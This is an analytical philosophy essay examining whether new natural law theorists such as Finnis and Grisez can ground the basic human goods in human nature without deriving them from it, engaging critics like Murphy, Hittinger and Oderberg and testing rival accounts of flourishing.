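Murphy does not think that Hume's point refutes derivationism. At most, it shows that natural lawyers need an account of the "bridge truths" that connect claims about human nature with claims about human goods. Grant's extra premise, that people ought to pursue the ends to which they are naturally inclined, is one candidate. Another is that human beings are to pursue whatever completes them.

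Pakaluk thinks that Aquinas's first principle is enough, because theoretical reason discovers that human life is good and the first principle connects good with pursuit. He thinks this is compatible with Aquinas's view that the precepts of natural law are self-evident, since a self-evident proposition needs no proof but may still take a lot of prior knowledge to understand. Aquinas's example is that an angel does not fill up a place. Understanding this depends on knowing that angels have no bodies, which scholars of his time disputed and he had to argue for at length. In the same way, Pakaluk thinks, "Human life is to be preserved" can be self-evident even though people learn from theoretical reason that life is good.

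Grisez had considered a deduction like this in 1965, with the precepts as conclusions from "The human good is to be sought" and a further premise about what promotes that good. He admitted that the objection about "is" and "ought" did not apply, because the opening premise already directs action. He rejected the deduction because he thought the first principle does not function as a premise at all, just as the principle of non-contradiction does not function as a premise in geometry.

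A derivationist might argue that good is to be pursued, that knowledge is a human good, and that knowledge is therefore to be pursued. If "good" in the second premise means "something to be pursued", anyone who knows that premise already knows the conclusion, and the deduction adds nothing. If "good" means "what completes human nature", the premise can be theoretical knowledge, but the deduction then needs the principle "What completes human nature is to be pursued". That principle is more definite than Aquinas's first principle as Grisez interprets it, and the derivationist has to explain how we know it.

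She could reasonably answer that the principle is self-evident, since it is hard to imagine what could support it and most people would accept it at once. The new natural lawyers can hardly object to self-evident practical principles. Her view would then rest on one such principle and a theory of human nature, while theirs rests on seven or eight such principles and doesn't need the theory. As Grant says, the choice between these options can't be settled by logic.

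If researchers established that human beings everywhere are naturally inclined to dominate outsiders, the bridge principle that people ought to pursue the ends to which they are naturally inclined would imply that they ought to dominate outsiders. Almost nobody would accept this conclusion. Some would give up the principle, and others would say that the inclination is not natural in the relevant sense or does not really complete anyone. Either way, they would be correcting the principle using what they already believe about which ends are worth having. This suggests that we are surer of the goods than of any principle from which we might deduce them.

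Bridge principles may still be useful. Murphy suggests that knowledge of the goods gained through inclination could partly support them, and a principle with this support might then help with harder cases. Early thermometers had to agree roughly with people's sense of hot and cold, but once people trusted thermometers, they could use them to correct that sense. Similarly, a principle that fitted life, knowledge and friendship might give some guidance about pleasure or marriage, on which careful people disagree. The argument against deduction does not exclude this modest derivationism, because the bridge principle itself directs action.

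### What people know without a theory

Murphy's main worry about derivationism is that derivation can't be the only way people know the goods. In Aquinas's theory, everyone knows the most general principles of the natural law. But most people have never worked through an argument from a metaphysical account of human nature to a list of goods, and many could not follow one. Murphy adds that Steven Jensen (2015) and Stephen Brock (2020) have defended derivationist accounts meant to take this worry into account.

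Derivationists can weaken the objection by requiring less knowledge of human nature. Oderberg accepts that people do not engage in elaborate philosophy when they make moral judgments. He requires only some understanding, "however attenuated", of the place inclinations have in human beings as a kind. Pakaluk thinks that people in general are familiar with human nature in the way they are familiar with the difference between quantity and quality, which few could define.

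Oderberg also has a good argument that people need some knowledge of this sort. Someone who attends only to his own inclinations learns what attracts him, which does not by itself show what is good for others. Aristotle claimed that all human beings desire to know, and Aquinas that human beings are social animals, and neither could have found this out by introspection. The point holds for children too. A boy who thinks his sister is better off understanding something than being muddled about it does not think the same of the cat, because he takes his sister to be the same sort of creature as himself.

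New natural lawyers can accept this, since they already treat factual knowledge, such as the boy's knowledge of what his sister is like, as a condition of insight and not a premise. The disagreement is now quite small. It is about whether the boy makes a rapid inference that he never states or has an insight that he couldn't have had without certain beliefs, and nobody could tell which by watching him.

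People's confidence in the goods is some evidence that they know them by insight rather than by deduction. A conclusion that rests entirely on a set of premises cannot reasonably be more certain than those premises, but most people are surer that health and friendship are worth having than of any general statement about human nature. A derivationist could reply that the boy relies on a familiarity with human beings that he could not fully put into words. That may be true, but if nobody can state the premises, it is difficult to check that there is a deduction.

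Oderberg thinks that theory is indispensable, at least in disputed cases. In the dispute about permanently unconscious patients, some people argue that staying alive is good only for someone who can pursue other goods. He replies that they have the dependence backwards. The other goods are worth pursuing only if life is good, which does not imply that life stops being good when they are out of reach. He is right about the logic, but his argument contains no premise about the human essence, so a new natural lawyer could use it unchanged. It also blocks only one way of arguing that the patient's life is not good for him, and does not prove that it is.

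In their 1981 reply to McInerny, which Grant quotes, Finnis and Grisez stated their claim more carefully than Finnis had the year before. They said they had never denied that people can reason from facts together with practical principles to conclusions about what to do. They denied only that people can reach such conclusions without any practical principle. Grant accepts this and concludes that a natural law theory whose precepts do not depend on anyone's desires needs at least one underived practical principle, but he points out that this leaves open which principle it is. The more ambitious claim, that the principles about life, knowledge, friendship and the other basic goods are each underived, therefore depends mostly on the evidence about how people know these goods.

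That evidence and the point about logic concern how we know the goods. Someone could accept both and believe either that friendship is good because it completes human nature or that it would be good whatever human nature was like.

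## How the goods depend on human nature without being inferred from it

In 1987 the American critics Lloyd Weinreb and Russell Hittinger accused the new natural lawyers of leaving nature out of natural law. Finnis answers that the goods do depend on human nature, although people do not infer them from it.

### Natural law without nature

Weinreb argued in *Natural Law and Justice* (1987) that natural law was originally a philosophy about humankind's place in nature. Rodes (1989), in *Natural Law and Justice (Book Review)*, explains that Weinreb meant a comprehensive theory about human beings in the cosmos, not just about how law relates to morality. Finnis starts from what a person has reason to do, so by Weinreb's standard he has dropped natural law's original subject.

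Hittinger, in *A Critique of the New Natural Law Theory*, examined whether Grisez and Finnis had recovered natural law in a way that avoids the usual modern objections. He concluded that they had not, because a natural law theory has to show how nature gives practical reason its norms. Murray (2009), in *The Role of Religion as a Basic Human Good*, calls the book the earliest major criticism of Grisez. According to Lisska in *Ethics Without God?*, McInerny made the same charge more briefly when he once called the theory "Natural Law without nature".

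In 2025, Arc of the Universe's *Natural Law Defended Anew* still listed "It is not grounded in human nature" among the objections that Moschella had to answer in her book. Hittinger, who gave the school its name, wrote the book's introduction.

Weinreb's complaint is partly about the label "natural law". Even if older writers mainly wanted to understand our place in the cosmos, a theory with a different aim may still be true. Grisez made a similar point against Hittinger. He said that he, Finnis and Boyle wanted to answer questions in ethics, law and moral theology, learning what they could from earlier work, rather than to retrieve an older theory.

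Hittinger's demand is more substantial. Grisez, in *A Critique of Russell Hittinger's Book*, took it to mean that we must first find out through theoretical philosophy what human nature is, and that human nature, understood in this way, must then direct action. He rightly pointed out that Hittinger never argued for this, but he then mostly repeated the argument against deducing an "ought" from an "is", which leaves open what part human nature plays.

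Hittinger mistakenly treated "tendencies" and "inclinations" as Grisez's other names for the goods. Grisez replied, "The goods are ends, not appetites." For example, a lonely man's longing for company is an inclination that belongs to his nature, and friendship is the good toward which it is directed.

### Finnis's answer

In *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980, pp. 33–34), Finnis denies that Aquinas inferred the first practical principles from propositions about human nature, or from anything else. But he accepts that if human nature were different, human duties would be different too. He writes that the basic goods are "what is good for human beings with the nature they have". In a 1987 essay on natural inclinations in Aquinas, he goes further and says that the goodness of all human goods depends on the nature those goods perfect.

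An angel, as Aquinas conceives it, is a mind without a body. It could know things and have friends, but it could not be healthy or have children. If human beings were like that, health and marriage would not be human goods, but knowledge and friendship still could be.

The angels also show that a human good need not be unique to human beings. Some interpreters of Aquinas start from Aristotle's argument that human life must have a distinctive function. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aquinas’ Moral, Political, and Legal Philosophy*, Finnis objects that the argument assumes that nature does nothing in vain. For Aquinas, that claim depends on a creator's reason, which he thought was provable but not self-evident. Finnis adds that an activity is not valuable just because it is distinctively human. Human beings are probably the only animals that forge banknotes, but that does not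 make forgery part of the human good.

### From objects to nature

Finnis bases his account of how we know human nature on a principle from Aristotle and Aquinas that we know a nature through its capacities, capacities through their acts, and acts through their objects. An act's object is what the act is directed to, as seeing is directed to colour. Aristotle says in *On the Soul* (book II, chapter 4) that to explain the power of thinking we must first say what thinking is, and before that consider what people think about. Aquinas applies this to the mind in question 87 of the first part of the *Summa*, where he argues that the mind first knows some object, then its own act of knowing it, and through that act knows itself.

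This order holds because nobody can describe a capacity, such as the solubility of Grisez's sugar, without saying what it is a capacity to do.

According to Finnis, the objects of human acts are goods such as coming to know something or being someone's friend. So we learn what human beings are partly by understanding what is good for them.

1. **The question.** A girl at the seaside notices that the water covers the rocks twice a day and wants to know why. The truth about the tides is the object she is after.
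2. **The inquiry.** She marks the high water with sticks, writes down the times, and asks a fisherman about the moon. An onlooker who did not know that she wanted an answer would see a child playing with sticks and then chatting to a fisherman. Once he knows her object, he can see that she is conducting a single inquiry.
3. **The capacity.** From the inquiry he learns what she is able to do. She can look for a cause that she cannot see, and give up an explanation because the times don't fit it.
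4. **The nature.** A being with this capacity is rational. Since she needs eyes, hands and a beach to use it, she is also an animal.

People reach the definition "rational animal" at the end of this process, whereas McCall wanted them to have it before they could recognise the goods. Grisez and colleagues partly support this order. They say that, apart from the knowing that happens without choice, people find out what knowing is only by trying to know.

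In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Finnis treats it as disputed whether the principle implies that people must understand the goods before they can know human nature adequately. The principle alone does not seem to imply this. The onlooker has to know that the girl wants an answer, but perhaps he need not see that the answer is worth having. Similarly, a zoologist can learn a lot about bowerbirds from the blue bottle tops they collect without seeing any point in collecting them himself.

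A defender can say that the girl's case is different, because she acts for reasons. She gives up an explanation because it is false, even if she liked it best. The onlooker can hardly understand this unless he knows why the truth matters to someone trying to find out. So a person with no practical knowledge at all probably could not give an adequate account of human nature. But this does not show that people must recognise each good before they can describe the corresponding part of human nature. A scholar who sees no value in religion may still understand very well what worshippers are doing.

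Some Thomists reject the order itself. Long (2020), in *Natural Law and Natural Rights and the Negation of the Objective Priority*, criticises Finnis for expressly denying that theoretical truth comes first in the derivation of practical reason. Finnis can agree that the girl must know some facts, such as that the sea rises and falls, before she can wonder about them, but he denies that she needs a theory of human nature.

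### Whether the explanation is circular

On Finnis's view, human nature explains why the goods are good, and the goods help us to know human nature. A doctor's reasoning has the same structure when she sees a child's rash, infers that he has measles, and then explains the rash by the measles. Her reasoning isn't circular, because the rash is her evidence for the measles and the measles is the cause of the rash. It would be circular only if her sole reason to believe he had a rash were her belief that he had measles.

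Finnis's view is therefore not circular as long as people can know the goods without relying on a theory of human nature, as practical insight is supposed to allow. But he cannot then use what he learns about human nature from the goods to confirm that they are good. Suppose a critic doubts that religion is a basic good, and a defender answers that human beings are religious by nature. If her only reason for saying so is that religion is a basic good, her argument is circular. She needs separate evidence, such as the studies of many cultures that Grisez and colleagues cite.

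The diagnosis also explains the rash only because doctors know more about measles than that it causes this rash. They know that it is a virus, spreads through the air, and causes a fever. If "measles" just meant "whatever is causing this rash", the diagnosis would explain nothing. In the same way, human nature can explain why friendship is good only if we know something about human beings besides the fact that friendship is good for them. We know, for example, that they depend on others for years as children, that they talk, and that they care what others think of them. But someone who knew enough facts of this kind might be able to work out that friendship would be good for them.

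### Murphy's argument

Murphy's doubt that anyone can ground the goods in nature and still reject derivationism entirely rests on what grounding involves. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy he equates showing that nature grounds the human good with showing that nature explains it, and he refers to a fuller treatment in his 2001 book. One way to spell out the argument is this:

1. Facts about human nature explain why friendship is good.
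2. Someone who knew those facts, and understood how they explain the goodness of friendship, could work out from them that friendship is good.
3. So it is possible in principle to infer this good from human nature.

Premise 2 is not true of every explanation. Untreated syphilis explains why a patient developed paresis, a kind of paralysis with dementia, but most people with untreated syphilis never develop it, so no doctor could have inferred the paresis beforehand. Our nature, however, makes friendship good for all of us. On Murphy's reading of Aquinas, having that nature is sufficient for certain things to be good for us. An explanation that strong does seem to allow the inference.

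Grisez, Boyle and Finnis offer a more interesting reply, although they were answering a different objection, that people must either discover a fulfilment already set by human nature or make it up. They think this is a false choice, because human nature includes practical knowledge and free choice, and people open up new possibilities by using them. An engaged couple, for example, can find out what their friendship as husband and wife will be like only by keeping their commitment. Someone who begins to inquire cannot know how far human knowledge will extend, perhaps over millions of years. So people develop the possibility of their own fulfilment, starting from practical principles that they did not choose.

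This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could work out the details of a good human life from an account of human nature. But Murphy needs to infer only the general goods. An observer could infer that friendship is good for social animals without foreseeing how any particular marriage would turn out.

A new natural lawyer could also appeal to the principle about objects to argue that the inference would be useless. If we learn what human nature is through the goods, then anyone who knew it well enough to infer the goods would already know them. But this argument works only if the person infers the same goods from which she learned about human nature. Dmitri Mendeleev found a pattern in the known elements and used it to predict others, including gallium, which a French chemist discovered a few years later. Similarly, someone might learn about human nature from life, knowledge and friendship,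 and then infer something about play or marriage.

The best reply distinguishes knowing that something fulfills human beings from seeing it as a reason to act. Suppose a man who has only ever seen in black and white learns everything about light and other people's eyes. He could always work out which tomatoes are red, but he would not see their redness. Similarly, someone who knew all the facts about human nature but had never had a practical insight might list every good correctly without seeing any of them as a reason to act.

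If that is right, Murphy's argument succeeds for the list of goods but not for the insight that they are to be pursued. Murphy may agree, since he accepts that derivationists need bridge truths. New natural lawyers could also accept this result, because it is consistent with their argument against deduction. The result fits less well with a remark in *Some Critical Notes on Russell Hittinger’s Book* (Grisez 1988), which Grisez sent to a few colleagues. He writes that he never tries to explain why practical reason is what it is, and does not expect anyone else to. Someone who thinks that human nature explains the goods should expect at least part of such an explanation.

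### How much the critics are right about

Finnis thinks that people can recognise a good without a theory of human nature, but he does not think that the same things would be good for every kind of creature. The blog Lex Christianorum (2011) misreads him when it calls his position "a massive concession, perhaps even a capitulation" to Hume on the ground that he makes no reference to nature in any sense.

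Other new natural lawyers are explicit about this. George says in *Natural Law* that human nature is determinate but complex. We are rational animals, and individuals who need company, so there are several kinds of human good. Grisez and his colleagues had already matched goods to aspects of human nature. Life is a good for human beings as living bodies, and knowledge is a good for them as rational. Skilful work and play are goods for them as both bodily and rational, because in these activities they use their bodies and other things to express meanings and serve purposes. Grisez and his colleagues add that this variety is not an accident of psychology or history.

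Oderberg has a better criticism. He grants that the new natural lawyers have at least an implicit account of what there is, but calls their approach "agent-centered" rather than "world-centered" because they begin with people's reasons for acting. His criticism can be taken further, since Grisez, Boyle and Finnis found the goods by asking what actions are for and related them to human nature only afterwards. Their list would have been the same without that second step. Hittinger is therefore right that human nature contributes little to the theory.

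This does not show that the theory is wrong. An experienced forager can know which mushrooms are safe to eat without knowing the chemistry that makes them safe. Besides an explanation of the goods, Hittinger wanted nature, as philosophers know it through theory, to direct practical reason. Finnis and Grisez have never conceded that it does. Grisez wrote in his notes that he did not object to a theoretical account of human nature, only to treating one as the source of the practical principles.

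### Grisez and Finnis compared

Well before Weinreb and Hittinger wrote, Grisez had said that human ends depend on human nature. Against Hittinger, he quoted his own 1967 encyclopedia article, which distinguishes what a person actually seeks as an ultimate end from what everyone *should* seek. The first is up to the person, but the second is settled in advance by human nature and the position that people cannot help having in the world. This is close to the subject that Weinreb thought modern natural lawyers had abandoned. Murray reports that metaphysics had been Grisez's main interest before he took up ethics.

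Finnis argued in *Practical Reasoning, Human Goods and the End of Man* (1985) that working out what the ultimate end is is a task for practical reason, not theoretical reason. The two claims are compatible, because human nature could set an end that people have to identify by thinking about what to do. Both men hold that the goods depend on human nature and that practical reason does not derive them from it. They differ mainly in emphasis. Finnis relies on the principle about objects, while the 1987 article he wrote with Grisez and Boyle gives more attention to freedom. The three agree there that "what one naturally is grounds all that one is to be", but they deny that given human nature settles by itself what people can become.

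Finnis's presentation changed more. In 1980 he mentioned the dependence of the goods on human nature only briefly, in defending his interpretation of Aquinas, and he said that people know their nature from the inside through their inclinations. In his later Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, they know it through the objects of their actions instead. Knowledge of human nature therefore comes later than it did in the 1980 book, because a person who feels an inclination is already experiencing part of her nature, while a person who sees the point of friendship is thinking about friendship rather than about her nature. The change fits his 2011 admission that his earlier account of inclinations was inaccurate. It has not satisfied his critics. The entry lists several, including Long, Lisska and McInerny, who think he denies or neglects the metaphysical foundations of the practical principles.

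In the same entry, Finnis says everyone agrees that people could not will or attain the goods "but for the given nature" of the human person. This claim is weaker than the one in his 1987 essay. Enjoying birdsong depends on being able to hear, but hearing is not what makes birdsong beautiful. A Platonist, who thinks that knowledge is good in itself, could accept that human beings could not pursue it without human minds, but not that its goodness depends on the nature it perfects.

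## Whether the theory is neutral about what grounds flourishing

If new natural law theory claimed only that people could not attain the goods without human nature, Platonists, Aristotelians and perhaps followers of Hobbes could all adopt it while still disagreeing about what makes the goods good. This neutrality would be useful in a society where people disagree about God and nature.

### Three kinds of neutrality

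Calling the theory neutral could mean three things. Neutrality of knowledge means a person can know the goods without holding any metaphysical view. Neutrality of method means the theory uses no metaphysical premise to establish that they are goods. Neutrality about grounds means the theory is consistent with every account of what makes them good.

New natural lawyers claim that people can know the basic goods without a view about what grounds flourishing, since they think a child can see the point of finding things out. They also claim that their method is neutral. *Is Contemporary Natural Law Theory a Beneficial Development?* (2005) quotes Finnis denying that anyone infers the first principles "from metaphysical propositions about human nature", or from anything else. *Natural Law Theory Contemporary* accordingly treats Finnis's 1980 book as the model of an "epistemological" trend, concerned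 with knowledge, as distinct from an "ontological" one.

In 1987 Grisez and colleagues wrote, more exactly, that knowing the practical principles in no way depends on theoretical arguments, but that their own *theory* of those principles presupposes "many theses of metaphysics and philosophical anthropology". A girl can know that her health is worth protecting without any of these theses, though a philosopher who wants to explain what she knows, and how it guides her choices, may need several.

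The theory could be neutral in knowledge and method without being neutral about grounds. What people know about the goods may conflict with some accounts of what makes them good, even if they learned it without any metaphysics. For example, Galileo explained the tides by the movements of the earth, and his mechanism implied one high tide a day. Most coasts have two, so he had to attribute the other to factors such as the shape and depth of the sea. A fisherman could know about both high tides without holding any theory of the tides, but what he knew still counted against Galileo's theory.

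One can test whether the theory is neutral about what grounds flourishing by comparing the possible grounds with three claims that new natural lawyers make. They hold that the basic goods give people reasons for desire, are aspects of persons' fulfilment, and are the same for all human beings.

| Possible ground | Goods give reasons for desire | Goods are aspects of persons' fulfilment | Goods are the same for all human beings |
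|---|---|---|---|
| Desire | Conflicts | Fits only if fulfilment means getting what one wants | Fits as far as people's desires agree |
| Pleasant experience | Fits in part | Conflicts | Conflicts, except for pleasure itself |
| Goods that exist independently of persons | Fits | Conflicts | Fits |
| A list with no further explanation | Fits | Fits, but "fulfilment" explains nothing | Fits, but without explaining why |
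| Fulfilment of a nature | Fits | Fits | Fits |

If an account of what grounds flourishing conflicts with the theory, anyone who accepts the theory must reject that account. The account could still be true, since the theory could be wrong.

### Desire

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Murphy explains that subjectivists think a thing is good because people desire it, or would desire it in suitable conditions. Hobbes could base a universal good on desire because he thought that everyone whose body works properly aims above all to avoid violent death. Murphy knows of nobody who defends this view today, because it is implausible that one desire dominates the others so completely. A modern follower of Hobbes could say instead that human beings share several strong desires, which happen to match the new natural lawyers' list.

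This would still conflict with the claim that goods give reasons for desire. In *Practical Reasoning, Human Goods and the End of Man*, Finnis says that people desire things because they seem desirable. Suppose a retired man is learning Welsh to read the poems his grandmother used to recite. If someone asks why, he will talk about the poems. If the poems were worth reading only because he wanted to read them, his explanation would be backwards. Grisez also wrote, in reply to Hittinger, that the basic goods give people reasons to act whether or not they find those goods attractive. On this view, a man who is too depressed to want company still has a reason to accept an invitation.

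A subjectivist can say that the depressed man would want company if he were well and thinking clearly. This gives the right result, but it raises the question of why those conditions count and his present ones don't. If the reason is that people who are well can see what is worth having, then the good explains the desire. If the reason is that they are in the proper condition for a human being, then human nature is part of the explanation, as it already was when Hobbes mentioned properly working bodies. She could also choose the conditions without giving a reason, but a new natural lawyer could not, because he thinks practical insight is knowledge of what is worth wanting.

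Grisez, Boyle and Finnis allow that people can act intelligently on feeling alone. In a note they added just before their 1987 article appeared, they suggested that some people who choose wrongly may only be satisfying hostile feelings by effective means, with no basic good as their reason. A man who plans revenge in this way gets what he wants, but that does not make revenge a good.

### Pleasant experience and the experience machine

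Crisp, in *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality*, defines hedonism as the claims that only pleasure is good for any being and that only its pleasantness makes it good. Someone might reject the first claim but borrow from the second, holding that knowledge and friendship are separate goods and that each is good because it is pleasant. Kraut (2024) describes a broader view called "experientialism", on which well-being consists of many goods, all of them experiences, and pleasure is only one element in a good experience. An experientialist could count awe at a mountain as good for reasons beyond its pleasantness.

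Finnis uses the experience machine against such views in *Fundamentals of Ethics* (1983). *Oxford Philosophy & the “Seamless Garment”*, James Hanink's 1984 review of the book, quotes Finnis's version. The machine would give you any experiences you chose while you floated in a tank, but you would have to plug in "for a lifetime or not at all". Finnis credits the idea to a 1974 book by Grisez and the writer Russell Shaw, and then to Nozick, whose version appeared the same year. He also compares it with Aristotle's example of living as a contented cow.

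The lifetime condition matters because someone could reasonably try the machine for a weekend, as people go to the cinema, but someone who plugs in for good is choosing what their whole life will consist of. Nozick says in *The Experience Machine* that people want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them, and he calls plugging in "a kind of suicide". Finnis says people reject a life on the machine as unworthy because it would be unsatisfactory for any person, even if it satisfied them completely. Hanink relates this to Aristotle's remark, which Finnis quotes, that nobody would choose to possess the whole world if he first had to become someone else.

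Suppose a woman spends forty years in a tank that feeds her experiences, and seems to have a close friend called Ruth. They talk, quarrel and make up, and the woman enjoys it all, but Ruth does not exist. If friendship were good because of the experience it gives, this friendship would be as good as a real one that felt the same. New natural lawyers have to deny that, because they think friendship consists partly in two people's choices to act for each other, and here only one person is choosing. They also hold that feelings as such fulfil only the part of a person that feels. The view that experience grounds the goods therefore conflicts with their claim that the goods are aspects of the fulfilment of the whole person. It also conflicts with their claim that the goods are the same for everyone, because it implies that friendship would not be good for someone who did not enjoy company.

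The machine affects some activities more than others. In a reply to Kraut, Theunissen argues that doing something can differ in an important way from having the experience of doing it, but that much depends on what the activity is and what counts as success. A mathematician in the tank could really prove a theorem, since that mostly takes having the right thoughts in the right order, but a surgeon could not really set a broken leg there. The thought experiment is therefore better evidence about friendship and skilled work than about some kinds of knowledge.

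People may also refuse the machine for reasons unrelated to what makes a life good, such as having children to look after or distrusting the engineers. One way to set these reasons aside is to imagine choosing for a newborn orphan, who has no commitments. Most people would probably still refuse to connect her for life, even if she would enjoy herself more in the machine. An experientialist can reply that they are relying on a habit of distrusting illusions, which usually end badly. That may be part of the explanation, but a new natural lawyer can't dismiss their refusal so easily, because he relies on similar judgments to establish the list of goods.

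If it is right to refuse Nozick's experience machine, experience is not what makes the goods good, but the refusal doesn't settle what does. Nozick's remark that people want to do things doesn't mention human nature, and a Platonist could also refuse the machine because it contains no real friends and little real knowledge.

### Goods that exist independently of persons

Murphy names Iris Murdoch as a defender of the Platonist view that some things are good in themselves, and says it is part of Michael Moore's natural law theory. The view fits two of the three claims well. If a painting is good in itself, everyone has a reason to look at it, whatever they want.

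Critics have accused Finnis of holding such a view without admitting it. Craig Paterson, in *Aquinas, Finnis and Non-naturalism*, reports Jean Porter's objection that Finnis writes about the basic goods as if they were Platonic forms with an existence of their own. Gerard Bradley and Robert George answered that the goods are underived, irreducible, self-evident and intrinsic to human beings. Paterson is sympathetic to Finnis but thinks this answer leaves the status of the goods unexplained.

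He is right about most of it. "Underived" and "self-evident" describe how people know the goods, so a Platonist could accept both. But a Platonist could not accept "intrinsic to human beings", because goods that are intrinsic to human beings can't exist apart from them. Bradley and George therefore do answer Porter's charge, although they say little about what the goods are.

Paterson recommends that Finnis draw on G. E. Moore, who held that goodness is a simple, non-natural property. This would not settle what makes things good, since a person's fulfilment could have that property as easily as a painting could. But Moore also claimed that a beautiful world would be better than an ugly one even if nobody ever saw either. This conflicts with new natural law theory, which holds that the basic good is the *experience* of beauty, since beauty that nobody experiences fulfils no one.

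Grisez and colleagues write that the basic goods give people their most basic reasons to act "because they are aspects of the fulfillment of persons". A Platonist might reply that this explains only why the goods motivate people, which is the subject of that part of the article. But Grisez and colleagues define a basic good as a reason for acting that needs no further reason, so on their account, explaining why something is such a reason also explains why it is a basic good.

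The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offers a compromise. *Joseph Raz as a Political Philosopher* (2022) explains that he assumes anything of value can be good for someone, but does not think everything of value is good *because* it is good for someone. On this view, a concert can be good for the audience because the music is beautiful, but the music's beauty does not depend on its doing them good. This is plausible about music, and a new natural lawyer could accept it as an account of what makes a piece worth hearing, but not as an account of the basic good itself, which is the listeners' participation in the music. The view is also hard to extend to health, which does not exist apart from the creature that has it.

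### A list with no further explanation

Someone could accept all the goods on the list, such as knowledge, friendship and life, but deny that anything makes them good. This is probably the easiest view to combine with Finnis's 1980 book, in which he mostly asks readers whether they agree that each item is worth having for its own sake.

In *Value*, a paper on Finnis's writings, Raz (2011) asks whether self-evidence and harmony identify values or constitute them. Self-evidence cannot ground values, because it can only identify them. Health was good for people before anyone understood that it was, so the understanding cannot be what made it good. Harmony is a more promising ground, because new natural lawyers think that friendship and inner peace are forms of it. But they do not think of life or knowledge in that way, so harmony could explain at most part of the list of basic goods.

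A bare list of goods is consistent with all three claims but leaves two of them unexplained. If nothing makes the goods good, "aspects of fulfilment" is just another name for the items on the list and cannot be a reason for including them. It would also be a remarkable coincidence that knowledge and friendship are good for every human being but not for any oak tree.

A defender of the bare list can say that every explanation stops somewhere, and that an Aristotelian cannot explain why it is good to fulfil one's nature either. That's true, but the Aristotelian leaves only one principle unexplained, and can explain why friendship is not a good for an oak. People are often surer of a fact than of its explanation, so the defender gains nothing by replying that people are surer of the individual goods than of any such principle.

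### A being that cannot die and a being that needs nobody

The remaining ground is the fulfilment of a nature, and one way to test it is to imagine a different nature and see whether the goods change too.

Suppose a rational being could not die, fall ill or suffer injury. Grisez and colleagues limit the basic goods to aspects of fulfilment that action can contribute to. Nothing anyone did could protect or restore this being's life, so life would not give it a reason to act, though it might be glad to be alive. Human beings do have such reasons, for example when they cross a road, and the difference is due to what the two kinds of being are.

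Friendship is a harder case, because people need friends in more than one sense. A hermit with plenty of food doesn't depend on anyone for it, but Finnis would still think he was missing something. *Practical Reasoning, Human Goods and the End of Man* describes a person with no share in friendship as "deprived and stunted". George (2010), in *Natural Law, God and Human Rights*, calls friendship and sociability "constitutive aspects of our flourishing".

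Finnis discusses Aquinas's example of a being that comes close to needing nobody. Aquinas thought that if only one soul existed, in communion with God, it would be perfectly happy, so the company of friends is not absolutely necessary for happiness. But even that soul has God for company. Suppose instead that a rational being is complete on its own and has no capacity for friendship that could go unused. Suppose also that the hermit has lost all wish for company, so that he and this solitary being are equally content.

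New natural lawyers would say that the hermit is badly off and that the solitary being isn't. A subjectivist who looks only at actual desires can't distinguish them, since neither wants company. An experientialist can't either, if their experiences are equally good. A Platonist can say that friendship is good in itself and that the solitary being is unable to attain it, as a blind man is unable to see paintings. But we think of the blind man as lacking something, whereas the solitary being doesn't seem to lack anything, any more than an oak does because it can't read. Someone with a bare list of human goods can't work out from it what would be good for a different kind of being.

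The example depends on the judgment that the contented hermit is missing something. Some readers will think he is doing well, and they will have less reason to believe that nature grounds the good of friendship. But for those who share Finnis's view of the hermit, it is hard to see what else could explain the difference between the two cases.

In their 1987 article, Grisez, Boyle and Finnis also argue that a thing's nature determines its capacity for fulfilment, so only what fulfils its nature can fulfil it. They use this premise to argue that God's own goodness cannot be the natural fulfilment of human beings, who would have to stop being human to be fulfilled by it. Someone neutral about what grounds flourishing could not use this premise. It doesn't follow that a nature must be a form in Aristotle's sense, or that nature settles everything, since they also think people open up new possibilities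 through free choice.

### Whether practical truth avoids the question

Defenders of neutrality can also say that practical principles do not need anything in the world to make them true, because they are not true in the way that descriptions are.

The 1987 article seems to support this, because it develops Grisez's idea that practical reason has its own kind of truth. According to Grisez and colleagues, a practical principle is true in that it anticipates a fulfilment people can achieve by acting on it and directs them towards that fulfilment. What people bring about conforms to the knowledge that guided them, whereas the principle does not conform to a reality that already exists, so "true" applies to practical principles only by analogy.

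Suppose two neighbours have not spoken since a quarrel about a fence. One sees that it would be good to be on friendly terms and takes the other some plums from his tree. If they make up, the world has come to match the principle that harmony with others is to be pursued, whereas before there was no harmony between them for the principle to describe.

But the neighbour could also have acted on the principle that bitterness is to be cultivated. He could have kept a diary of grievances, and in time the world would have matched that principle too. If a principle were true just because people could bring about what it directed them to, this one would be as true as the other. Grisez and colleagues can answer that bitterness does not fulfil anyone, or satisfies only a fragment of a person at the expense of the rest. They likewise explain moral falsehoods such as "One must look out for number one"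 as incomplete directions to human fulfilment. But both answers assume that some outcomes fulfil people and others don't, whatever anyone chooses to pursue. The account of practical truth therefore depends on an account of fulfilment and can't replace one.

New natural law theorists grant that the possibility of fulfilment presupposes human nature, with its capacities and inclinations. They deny only that the first principles are true because they conform to that nature. This denial is a philosophical commitment, and it rules out Moore's view that "Knowledge is good" reports a property of knowledge, the view of some Thomists that the first principles are true because they conform to human nature, and the view that practical judgments are neither true nor false.

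The three also ask why theoretical and practical truth both count as truth. They answer that in both cases the human mind and its objects conform to the mind of God, who makes some things true only through human action. An atheist could keep the rest of the account and say instead that in both cases thought and world match, and that the two kinds differ only in which has to fit the other. She would then have a slightly different theory of practical truth.

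### Free choice and the living body

Grisez, Boyle and Finnis say their theory presupposes that human intelligence is not reducible to matter, that human persons and their actions have an uncaused cause, and, perhaps most important, that people can choose freely. They defend these views in other works.

A determinist, who thinks that prior causes settle every choice, can still see that friendship is good and visit a friend. So knowing the goods doesn't require a view about freedom. But a determinist can't accept the whole theory, because it includes an argument from free choice to the incommensurability of options, and some of its goods consist partly in free choices.

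The commitment to freedom also rules out some views that do ground the goods in human nature. The three say that free choice is incompatible with Aristotle's assumption that human life has a single natural end. They think that if nature had fixed one complete fulfilment for everyone, people could not choose freely among different ways of living well. An Aristotelian who thinks contemplation is the natural end of human life would therefore disagree with them, despite accepting every claim in the table.

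The other major commitment is that a human person is a living body. Finnis warns against accounts of reasons for acting that are "exclusively rationalistic", because human beings are animals and their bodily life is part of their well-being. Tollefsen reports that the school's sexual ethics rests partly on this view of the person as an organism.

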